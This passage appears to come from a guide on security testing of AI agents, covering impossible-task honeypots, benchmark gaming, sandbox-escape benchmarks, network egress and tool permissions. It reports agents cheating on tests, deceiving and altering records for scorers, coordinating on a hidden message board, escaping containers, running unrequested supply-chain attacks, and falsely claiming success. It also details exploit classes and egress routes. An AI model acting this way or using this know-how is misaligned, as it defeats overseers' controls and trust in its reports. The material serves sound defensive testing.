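The clearest figures for Google's models come from the competitions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which was not part of the competition. Both rates are much higher than the rate over all attempts, because the selected attacks had already worked on at least one model.

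Most of these tests put a model into scenarios that the tester built. Gray Swan has also started a three-week bug bounty that pays for successful injections against the harnesses companies use in their products. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, though Reflection is one of the sponsors. A successful attack on such a product shows what an outsider can do with its real tools and safeguards in place, so the company can act on the result without guessing whether it applies to the product.

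## Testing with impossible tasks and tempting shortcuts

Planted instructions show what an attacker can get an agent to do. An agent can also come under pressure without an attacker, when its task has no permitted solution but a forbidden one is easy to reach. Testers can create this situation on purpose and record which boundaries the agent crosses.

### Building the test

Suppose the coding agent gets a ticket to make a failing price check pass. Under the specification, returning customers get a 10% discount, but the check passes only if the discount is 15%. The agent has been told that the specification takes priority and that it must not change the check. The tester leaves the check editable anyway and plants a canary in a nearby configuration file. The canary looks like a password to the server where the company stores all its checks. An honest agent writes code that follows the specification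 and reports the contradiction.

If the check passes, the agent has cheated, because no permitted solution exists. Scoring is simple because nobody has to interpret the agent's motives. But the pass rate doesn't count agents that tried a shortcut and failed. The canary catches some of those, because it records any use of the password, even if the agent gained nothing from it.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) is an early controlled version of this design. It consists of coding tasks altered to be impossible, so a model can complete them only by cheating. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

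The rate of shortcut use on impossible tasks is hard to interpret alone, so the test needs controls. One is a solvable version of the same ticket, with the specification corrected to 15% and everything else unchanged. If the agent uses the planted password just as often on the solvable version, it probably tries any password it finds, whether or not the task is possible.

Another control is an explicit scope rule. The tester runs the task once with a list of off-limits files and credentials and once without it, because an agent that uses a password it wasn't told to avoid may have misunderstood what it was allowed to use.

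The agent also needs an honest way to report failure, such as a tool that marks a ticket as unsolvable and sends it to a person. Without one, the only way to finish may be to submit something that passes. If the agent crosses the boundary much less often with the tool, the company has found a simple fix for its real product. The tester should offer the same tool on the solvable twin to check whether the agent gives up on tickets it could have solved, which would make it less useful.

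Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated can't replace a canary, because the agent may not admit it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers hacking exercises in which leaving the defined scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal counted as cheating. When asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action.

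All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. These rates are lower bounds, because AISI used another model to search the logs and that model may have missed some attempts.

Unlike *ImpossibleBench*, AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods matter a great deal. The two findings may be compatible. On an ordinary exercise, a stronger model is more likely to find the intended solution and so has less need to cheat, but on an impossible task its extra skill can only help it find a shortcut.

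### The unsolved tasks in ExploitGym

The best-documented case of impossible tasks leading agents to break rules was an accident. It involved ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks on the agents' message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

If the 93% refers to distinct tasks, then out of every 100 tasks on the board, 93 came from the 198 unsolved ones and 7 came from the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore

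(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to appear there. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. The same figures limit how many solvable tasks can have appeared. Even if all 198 unsolved tasks were on the board, they could make up 93% of the total only if no more than about 16 of the other 700 were there too.

This ratio counts each task once, whether one agent mentioned it or fifty did, so it doesn't mean that an agent with an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to join the board. Part of the difference must also exist because an agent stops once it solves its task, and then has no more chances to find a message board.

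The agents' logs support the view that the impossible tasks mattered. Wijk and colleagues found that agents with such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Since the tasks involved flaws in existing software, the agents often thought of downloading other versions, which led them to the package service where the board was. The agent that started the main board had worked out that its assigned flaw could not give it the answer, and it asked other agents for ideas in its first message.

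A list of unsolved ExploitGym tasks may leave out the impossible tasks on which cheating worked. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw. If that share applies to tasks as well, between 269 and 359 tasks are impossible, which is more than the 198 unsolved tasks. Either the estimate is too high, or models have produced correct answers to at least 71 impossible tasks by a route the benchmark was not meant to allow.

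ExploitGym's instructions did include a clear rule that agents must use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used any other approach. Within hours, agents on the board had found a general way to calculate the answer to any task. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed a strict scorer would read their logs and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the calculated answers would have earned full marks.

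Faced with the threat of disqualification, many of these agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer instead of giving up, and some tried to alter the records they expected it to read. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face began with this search. Expecting a rule to be enforced can therefore lead an agent to do something more serious than take the shortcut the rule forbids. Testers who add a scope rule should check whether agents take new kinds of forbidden action, as well as whether they take the old one less often.

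The link OpenAI found between larger reasoning budgets and joining the board is a problem for ceiling testing in general. A large budget brings out more of a model's ability but also gives a stuck agent more time to leave the task, so testers need stronger containment as they raise the budget.

### What training had rewarded

The agents may have learned to look for such routes in training, before the evaluation. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found cases in which out-of-bounds probing had been rewarded. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make it show a specific update time. The interface did not let it set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The post then showed the right time, so the grader gave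 a positive reward.

OpenAI's review shows that the rate of out-of-bounds probing rose during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. Probing was particularly common when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working.

A rising rate does not prove that the rewards caused the rise, because the model was also becoming more capable. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to repeat part of the training with the faulty tasks repaired. Still, the mechanism is well understood and the rewarded examples are specific. Together they suggest that a model's behaviour on an impossible task depends partly on how many badly built tasks were in its training, which an outside tester usually cannot know.

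### Looking for shortcuts before the agent does

Instead of waiting for an agent to find a shortcut, testers can search the benchmark for one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a program called BenchJack for this purpose. They began with known cases of task gaming and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

- The agent and the program that scores it share an environment.
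- The agent can reach the correct answers.
- The scoring program runs code that the agent supplies.
- The agent's output can manipulate an AI judge.
- The scorer matches text too loosely.
- The scoring logic accepts something easier than the task.
- The scorer trusts results that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The coding agent first sets up the benchmark and maps where the scorer handles anything the tested agent controls. It then checks the benchmark against the eight classes and lists the location and severity of each flaw it finds. Finally, it builds an exploit designed to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

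Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks for software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and command-line work. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of the ten, the exploit scored nearly 100% without solving any tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a nine-line file could make every test report a pass, because the scorer accepted test results from an environment that the submitted code could change.

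BenchJack finds some of the actions an agent can reach. It shows that an agent can get a perfect score by cheating, but not how often agents will do so. Finding a shortcut is also easier for BenchJack than for a typical agent, because BenchJack can study the whole benchmark beforehand. Testers can use BenchJack to locate a shortcut, put a canary there, and then run ordinary agents to see how many of them use it.

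Wang and colleagues also added a repair step and had BenchJack attack the benchmark again after each patch. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10%. On two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack could find no hackable tasks after at most three rounds, though a stronger auditor might still find some. Benchmarks with a fatal flaw, such as a scorer that shares the agent's environment, would presumably need to be redesigned.

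### One model with three scores

Task gaming creates security problems and also distorts measurements of capability. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied the solution from the project's history for roughly a quarter of its correct answers. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%, assuming the model could not have solved any of those problems without copying.

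METR faced a larger version of this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

Counting every run with cheating as a failure lowers the horizon too much if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly but took a shortcut because it was quicker. Counting those runs as successes raises the horizon and credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out avoids both mistakes but changes the mix of tasks, since models may cheat most on the ones they find hardest. METR wanted to know how the model would have performed without the shortcuts, and none of these rules can show that.

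The only real remedy is to close the shortcuts and run the tasks again, which takes time. AISI reviews logs by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. It also warns that this work slows evaluations, and that shorter release cycles may leave outside testers too little time for it.

A gamed run is still useful in a ceiling test. If Sol got past a control to cheat, the run is weak evidence about whether it can do the assigned task, but it proves that Sol could get past that control. A tester should therefore remove the run from the capability score and add the action to the list of reachable actions.

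### AISI's supply-chain simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

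This test put pressure on Astra by first giving it a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, a report by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Astra then proposed an attack on targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for a piece of third-party software and used invented identities to get a reviewer to accept it. No real project or person was involved.

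The 29.2% figure includes only completed attacks, yet it is more than twice the 12% of runs with any malicious action in the AISI test described in Astra's system card. The set-up or the version of the model must therefore have been different. Starting the agent after a series of failures may explain part of the difference. It also makes testing more efficient, because the agent reaches the tempting situation immediately instead of after hours of work.

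AISI varied the scope rule, and Astra occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet even when the instructions limited the exercise to a list of local systems. Those runs are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, although Punto Informatico reports that Astra sometimes justified the attack by saying that it was harmless or that nothing prohibited it.

The weakest part of the design is the automated reply to requests for permission. Astra often asked before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Because Astra may have thought it had consent for some of its attacks, the 29.2% does not show how many it would have carried out after a clear "no". Running the same situation with a refusal, an approval and no reply would show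 how much the answer matters. This would be useful to companies whose agents work overnight, when requests probably often go unanswered.

The result seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that its alignment evaluations show Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 flags of at least moderate severity for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

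Both results can be true, because Astra may misbehave less often than Sol across a broad range of tasks but go much further in one particular situation. Completing a supply-chain attack also takes skill, so part of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may reflect ability. Ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate. A company deciding whether to give Astra open internet access should give more weight to the AISI simulation, which is closer to a test of the ceiling, than to the broad average, which is closer to a typical rate.

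AISI considers awareness of the simulation to be the main limitation. A model that notices it is in a simulation might hold back because someone is watching, or attack freely because nothing is real, so the direction of the error is unknown. AISI concludes from the logs and earlier incidents only that it is "possible" Astra would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. In one of those incidents, which was AISI's own, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs on the live internet.

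### Are impossible tasks realistic?

One objection to these tests is that people are unlikely to give an agent an impossible task and leave a password within its reach, so a high rate of cheating might reflect the design of the test more than the agent. OpenAI makes a similar point about the Hugging Face intrusion, which it attributes to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that included impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

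OpenAI's records weaken this argument because they include several tasks that were unintentionally impossible. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to break through the package service to reach the files. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach, and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of its training make it hard to catch them all.

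The same thing happened at AISI, where a configuration mistake made one of its hacking exercises impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Shortcuts that testers didn't plan are common too. When CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating, it found that models had looked up walkthroughs and answers to hacking exercises online.

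All of these cases come from training or evaluation, where developers run huge numbers of automatically generated tasks. It is unknown how often agents in ordinary companies get impossible tasks, but it seems likely to happen fairly regularly, since tickets refer to deleted documents, expired passwords and servers that no longer exist. However, an ordinary agent has a smaller budget and a person it can ask, which should both make it less likely to try to get around whatever is blocking the task.

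The complaint is right that a rate from impossible tasks applies only to impossible tasks. Suppose 2% of a company's tickets are impossible and the agent crosses a boundary on 5% of those. Over 10,000 tickets, that is 200 impossible tasks and about 10 crossings, or 0.1% of all tickets. Quoting 5% as the agent's normal rate would be misleading, but 10 crossings might still be too many if one of them involves the production database.

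A model can also become familiar with artificial tests, and it may resist temptations similar to those in its training but still give in to a new one. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to clarify how its honeypot evaluation, a test with a planted temptation, relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also stated in the revision that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

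Companies can avoid some of this artificiality by building tests from their own history. Tickets that staff closed as unsolvable provide real impossible tasks, and testers can put canaries where engineers have found stray passwords and open permissions. A tester only has to restore the old environment, replace the real credentials with canaries, and give the agent the ticket.

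## Testing the sandbox and the network boundary

A stuck agent that looks for forbidden routes can do much less damage if none of them leads out of its sandbox. Testers check for a way out by attacking the sandbox and its network connections one layer at a time, because an overall result of "no escape" would not show which layer stopped the agent or whether it was the last one left.

### The layers and what counts as proof

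The lightest kind of sandbox, such as Claude Code's, restricts a single process, or running program, on an otherwise ordinary computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a privileged program outside Claude Code's sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can let a command run outside it.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system, but it normally shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces permissions. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let the program escape. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early sandbox in which OpenAI addressed this risk with gVisor, software that imitates the machine's resources so that the container doesn't use them directly. The sandbox also had firewall rules that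 blocked every connection the experiment didn't need.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host, the physical computer it runs on. If a container runs inside a virtual machine, an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. Network rules limit which addresses the agent's code can contact. The systems these rules allow it to use, such as a package proxy, are called permitted services.

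| Layer | What the test tries to show | What proves that the layer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The program cannot touch files outside its directory | It reads or changes a canary file elsewhere on the machine |
| Container | Code inside cannot reach the machine running the container | It reads a canary file in that machine's filesystem |
| Virtual machine | Full control of the virtual machine gives no control of the host | It reads a canary file on the host |
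| Host | An intruder on the host cannot move to other machines | Somebody uses a canary credential on a neighbouring machine |
| Network rule | Traffic reaches only approved addresses | A canary server outside records a connection |
| Permitted service | The service does only its intended job for the agent | A canary server records a request that the agent made the service send |

An untouched canary is good evidence of isolation only if the test itself worked. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows that neither the agent nor the model judging it could read a planted canary file, although both still functioned. Confirming that they functioned matters because a crashed container would also leave the canary untouched. If isolation is unavailable, the run records a failure instead of continuing without it. The paper claims only filesystem isolation, because the container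 needed a network connection to reach the model.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader check with 51 tests that imitate untrusted code: 19 look for sensitive information, 17 concern access to files, 8 try to communicate with the outside, and 7 try dangerous operations such as shutting down the machine. On Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems, the sandbox blocked all the communication attempts and dangerous operations. The tests did find keys among the settings visible inside the container, so the platform's developers reviewed whether they had to be there. On a researcher's laptop, all the communication tests succeeded, and so did the attempts to shut the machine down.

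The laptop results also help validate the tests. SandboxEval records "denied" whenever the code doesn't return the expected result, so a faulty test could make a sandbox look strong. For the riskier actions, Rabin and colleagues used harmless stand-ins, such as checking whether the code had permission to change a file. This is sensible, but weaker evidence than a changed canary.

The type of sandbox is only a rough guide to its strength. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted how many of 14 system features associated with past attacks were reachable inside five products. The count was 5 for gVisor, 11 for an ordinary container product, and 7, 11 and 12 for three products that use small virtual machines. These counts do not rank the products by strength, because a reachable feature may not be exploitable, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in a virtual machine's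 own kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Strength also depends on updates, and one product's default self-hosted version had gone 399 days without a new version of its virtual-machine engine.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, AISI and a researcher at the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well agents break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as a sandbox within a sandbox. The agent works in a container inside a virtual machine and has to read a short text, the flag, from a file in the virtual machine. Submitting the correct flag shows that the agent got out of the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities. An agent's own claim of success doesn't count, which matters because DeepSeek-R1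 falsely claimed success in 86.7% of its failed runs.

The benchmark has 18 scenarios. Four involve the orchestration software, which manages containers across many machines, and some of these include accounts with excessive rights. Eight involve the runtime, which runs an individual container, and their weaknesses range from careless settings to flaws in the runtime itself. The other six involve the kernel and how the container is separated from it.

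The attacker model favours the agent. The agent starts with a command line and, in most scenarios, full administrator rights inside the container. It can reach the virtual machine and the internet over the network. It knows that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness is present. Nobody monitors it, so it doesn't need stealth. The test excludes attacks on hardware or the hypervisor and attempts to persuade the people running it. The prompt presents the exercise as authorised security work, so the results show whether an agent can escape, not whether it would try to unasked.

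A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty by how long a professional was expected to need, from 1 (less than ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours). Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and mostly agreed. In the first round, nine models had five attempts at each scenario, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of its 90 attempts. Its success rate was 40% at level 3 and zero at levels 4 and 5, so it must have escaped in all 30 attempts at the two easiest levels. GPT-5 did about equally well, escaping in 50% of attempts overall and 40% at level 3. Smaller models could often exploit the simplest mistakes but did much worse on anything harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of attempts overall, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

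GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped working before its budget ran out in 92.3% of its failures, often after asking for proof of authorisation, while Opus 4.5 always carried on. GPT-5.2's low score therefore probably partly reflects its propensity to stop, not just its ability to escape.

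Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount. Many attempts cost only about $1. The logarithmic trend is an average over very different flaws, and Marchand and colleagues warn that an agent that fails to exploit a flaw with 100,000 tokens may still succeed with more.

In a separate experiment, the agents received a hint that named the weakness, which made the test closer to an attack by an insider. With small token budgets, the hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle at that stage. With more than about 100,000 tokens, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

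While Marchand and colleagues were building the benchmark, models found four unintended ways to get the flag. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the planned one. The login details are the more useful warning for other testers because they let the agent get around the container without breaking it.

All 18 scenarios use publicly documented kinds of flaw. This makes the benchmark repeatable, but a model could do well on it without being able to discover a new flaw. AISI also keeps a private set of tests.

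AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which summarises the first round, reports that no model solved the hardest scenarios. Within about two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in every scenario. It succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts (about 84%), and in all 14 failures its environment had stopped responding after the model's own actions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two-thirds of their attempts.

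The updated paper exaggerates the improvement by comparing Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5. The 100% is the share of scenarios solved at least once in five attempts, while the 56% is a success rate per attempt. The 56% also doesn't match the 49% given elsewhere in the paper. The newer models also had 40 times the token budget. The improvement is still large, and the public benchmark now has little room to measure further progress.

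Companies should now assume that a leading model will eventually find any documented flaw they leave in a container. The benchmark cannot show how the same model would do against a fully updated container. Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on containers alone, citing guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine is the bare minimum.

### Why a list of destinations understates egress

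Taking control of a virtual machine may not be enough for an agent to reach the internet. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the outbound network rule still held. OpenAI reports that the agent reached the internet only by exploiting a package service it had permission to use.

Companies usually write their network rules as an allowlist, a list of destinations that the agent may contact. Suppose the coding agent's allowlist contains a package proxy, the repository server and an internal name server. The proxy can contact the whole internet, the repository server can contact the build server, and the name server forwards queries to name servers outside the company. An agent that took over all three services could reach the build server and any site on the internet. Egress through another service's connections is called transitive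 egress, and engineers can trace it with the same loop that maps an agent's reachable actions.

Data can also leak through a permitted service that has no software flaw. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the allowlist includes their address. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents through that address to an attacker's account. The sandbox and the allowlist both worked as designed. Anthropic now treats each allowed address as granting access to every function available there, and checks that requests to its servers belong to the current session.

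Several indirect channels are easy to overlook:

- Name lookups: before a program can contact a site by name, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address. If the company's name server passes the question on, some information leaves the network even when the rules block the connection that would normally follow.
- Caches and mirrors: these keep local copies of web pages or software packages so that the agent needs no direct connection. Many fetch missing items on request, so the agent can cause outside traffic without sending any itself.
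- Shared storage: if one agent can write to a place that another can read, the two can communicate. If the second has internet access, the first may have an indirect route out.

OpenAI's package mirror also worked as shared storage, so the agents could leave one another notes there without exploiting a flaw. A test that counted only outside connections would have missed this communication.

SandboxEval's communication tests cover name lookups and cloud storage, but only by trying to use them directly. Dyff also allows traffic to a few internal addresses that the platform needs, and the tests don't show what an agent could reach by taking over the systems there. Research on this problem seems thin, since only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review had network egress control as its main subject.

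### An egress test plan

A company can test for transitive egress in five steps:

1. List every permitted destination, including those the platform needs for itself, such as name servers, logging systems and the connection to the model.
2. Treat each destination as compromised, and record what it can contact, which credentials it holds and which other systems read from it.
3. For each onward connection, look for a second, independent control that would still block it.
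4. Plant a canary at the end of each route, then try to reach it.
5. Repeat the test after every configuration change.

For the second step, the tester should have administrator access to a test copy of the service instead of spending weeks looking for a flaw in it. This is called an assume-breach test, and it lets the tester go straight to finding out what an attacker in control of the service could do next.

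GitLab suggests letting a package proxy connect only to the registries it serves, which are the public sites that distribute packages. It also advises blocking administrative functions that builds never use, watching for unusual traffic, and securing any service an untrusted program can contact as if that service were exposed to the internet. With these limits, an agent that took over the proxy in the example could no longer use it to reach the whole internet. The agent could still reach the registries, and some registries accept uploads from the public, so the tester should check whether data could leave that way.

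A second control adds more protection if it fails independently of the first. Suppose two controls each fail against 5% of attacks. Both fail against only 0.25% if their failures are independent, but against 5% if every failure comes from an attacker getting into one administrator account that manages both. Claude Cowork's original design had six isolation mechanisms, but only two operated outside the virtual machine's kernel. An agent with full control of the virtual machine could have disabled the other four, so a test that starts with the agent in full control should count only the two outside the kernel.

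Before the test, someone should trigger each canary from an unrestricted machine to check that the alarm works. Canaries outside the sandbox are particularly useful when the company cannot monitor activity inside it. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork also kept out its customers' security-monitoring software, so stronger isolation had made it harder for customers to notice an attack.

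Engineers should give the most attention to the parts they wrote themselves. In Anthropic's products, the established hypervisors and system filters held, but the custom program that checked outbound traffic failed. Few people outside the company had attacked it.

Testers should also repeat the test for different tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend auditing an agent's permissions for each task instead of using one permissive default, because a connection that one task needs may give the agent an unnecessary way out of the sandbox during another. Testers should also repeat the test when a permitted service changes, even if the sandbox has not.

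CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the company's attacking agents have escaped an environment with seven independent layers of control. CrowdStrike is describing its own system, and the value of the claim depends on how hard the agents tried and whether the test assumed that any of the layers had already failed.

### Scoring sandboxes layer by layer

Buyers could compare sandboxes more easily if testers described them in the same way. georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy*, an open project that appeared in March 2026, scores every product separately on seven layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A 0 means no control, and a 1 means a control that the agent's program can ignore. At 2, software enforces the limit but an operator could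 change it. At 3, the kernel enforces it and the program cannot undo it. A 4 means the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as when there is no network device. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the control distinguishes between resources.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, explains how the project uses these scores. The project considers data theft addressed if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. A company that combines several products takes the highest score at each layer. The project has scored 26 products, mostly from their documentation, but it also provides a program for testing a real sandbox.

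These rules could miss transitive egress. A network rule enforced by the kernel might score 3 and still allow traffic to a package proxy that can reach the entire internet. Taking the highest score at each layer is also risky when two products control different routes. If one removes the sandbox's network device and the other lets a tool outside the sandbox contact any address, the agent can still reach any address through that tool.

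Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, instead define 15 dimensions for judging what a sandbox test supports, and limit any claim about real use to the strength of its weakest necessary evidence. Under this rule, a claim that no data can leave would need a test of the permitted services, however good the test of the container was. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to calculate an overall score because operators face different threats. They also leave one product's record of published flaws unranked, since having no published flaws may just mean that nobody has looked. Separate scores serve a buyer better, provided each is labelled as coming from a test or from documentation.

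### Weak sandboxes or capable models

Coder's chief executive used public statements to try to score the environment behind the Hugging Face intrusion. He gave the network layer a 2 and the credential layer 0 or 1, but found too little information to score several others. He argues that many sandboxes are so badly built that escaping them reveals little about the model, and that a properly configured one would have changed the course of the incident.

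There is good evidence that weak sandboxes are common. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of containers ran with elevated privileges, and the easiest SandboxEscapeBench scenarios reproduce mistakes that developers make in practice. An agent may also escape in the course of another task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that an agent asked to find a flaw in a carefully checked security library has a reason to escape, because breaking out of an average container may be easier. The paper also criticises current benchmarks for relying almost entirely on the model's good behaviour instead of on the limits around it.

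How strong a sandbox needs to be depends on the model inside it. In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, no model escaped the containers in the five hardest scenarios. About two months later, Mythos Preview escaped from all five with a larger token budget, though the containers were no weaker.

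## Testing tool permissions and credentials

An agent can do harm without escaping its sandbox if the tools and credentials inside allow it. Testers therefore check what each tool can actually do and what each credential gives access to, and compare this with what the task requires.

### Why tools grant more than they seem to

Suppose the coding agent has a tool with the description "reply to the customer who filed the ticket", and the function behind it takes an address and some text. If the function accepts any address, the agent can send any text to anyone. The description only guides the model, and the software enforces only its own checks on the arguments. Similarly, a database tool that accepts any query lets the agent read every table the tool's login can read, even if the task concerns a single order.

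Some tools also have effects that their descriptions leave out. *AgentTrap* (2026) tests agents with "skills", which are third-party add-on packages of instructions and helper programs. In some of its 91 malicious tasks, a helper program does the visible job but also reads secrets or sends data out. In others, an email workflow adds an extra recipient. Such skills exist outside benchmarks too. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent.

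Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read internal documents and post public replies can copy the documents into its replies. Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. *ASTELD* points out that prompt injection then becomes a way around authorisation, because an outsider's text can trigger actions that the outsider isn't authorised to take.

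Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory contained the billing records. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The write succeeded because the compiler used its own permission, and it had no way to detect that it was doing so on the user's behalf.

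The coding agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses the company's token to follow instructions in a stranger's ticket. One remedy is to give the ticket tool only the access rights of the customer who filed the ticket. The agent then could not read other customers' tickets on that customer's behalf, however persuasive the request.

### A tool test

The test starts with an inventory of each tool's real effects. An engineer runs the tool in a copy of the environment and records every file, message and setting that changes. *AgentTrap*'s software automates this by giving each task a fresh workspace and logging every side effect it can observe. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) treats reading metadata, reading message content, reading preferences and changing something as separate permissions, which is a useful way to divide the inventory.

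The tester then calls each tool with arguments outside the task, such as another customer's ticket number, an address outside the company, or a whole folder instead of one file. A script should make these calls, because a model might never try them.

To test combinations of tools, the tester lists the tools that can read private data and the ones that can send data out, then tries every pair. The coding agent might read private data through the ticket tool, the repository and the command line, and send it out through ticket replies, the package proxy and the command line. That makes nine pairs, including two in which the same tool both reads and sends. For instance, the agent could read one customer's ticket and quote it in a reply to another customer. The tester puts a canary phrase in each private source and checks which pairs can send it out.

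Finally, the tester carries out the harmful action in every way the tools allow and checks whether an approval step covers each one. A company that requires approval for emails but not for calendar invitations leaves a gap, because an invitation can carry the same text to the same outsider. Approval must also come before the action. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since patched, that took effect before users had decided whether to trust a project. One let the project's code run, and the other could leak the user's keys.

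The approval request should show the tool call's actual arguments, since the agent's summary of them may be wrong. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* recommends a preview of each change and stronger confirmation for bulk actions.

### A credential test

| Question | How to test it | Result that needs a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Which secrets can the agent see? | Search files, settings, logs and stored notes from inside the sandbox | A secret that the task doesn't use |
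| What does each one open? | Try a copy with the same rights on every system that might accept it | It opens a system outside the task |
| Is it shared or long-lived? | Look for other holders, and try it again after the task ends | Others hold it too, or it still works |
| Does the server enforce its scope? | Contact the server directly with a request outside the scope | The server carries out the request |
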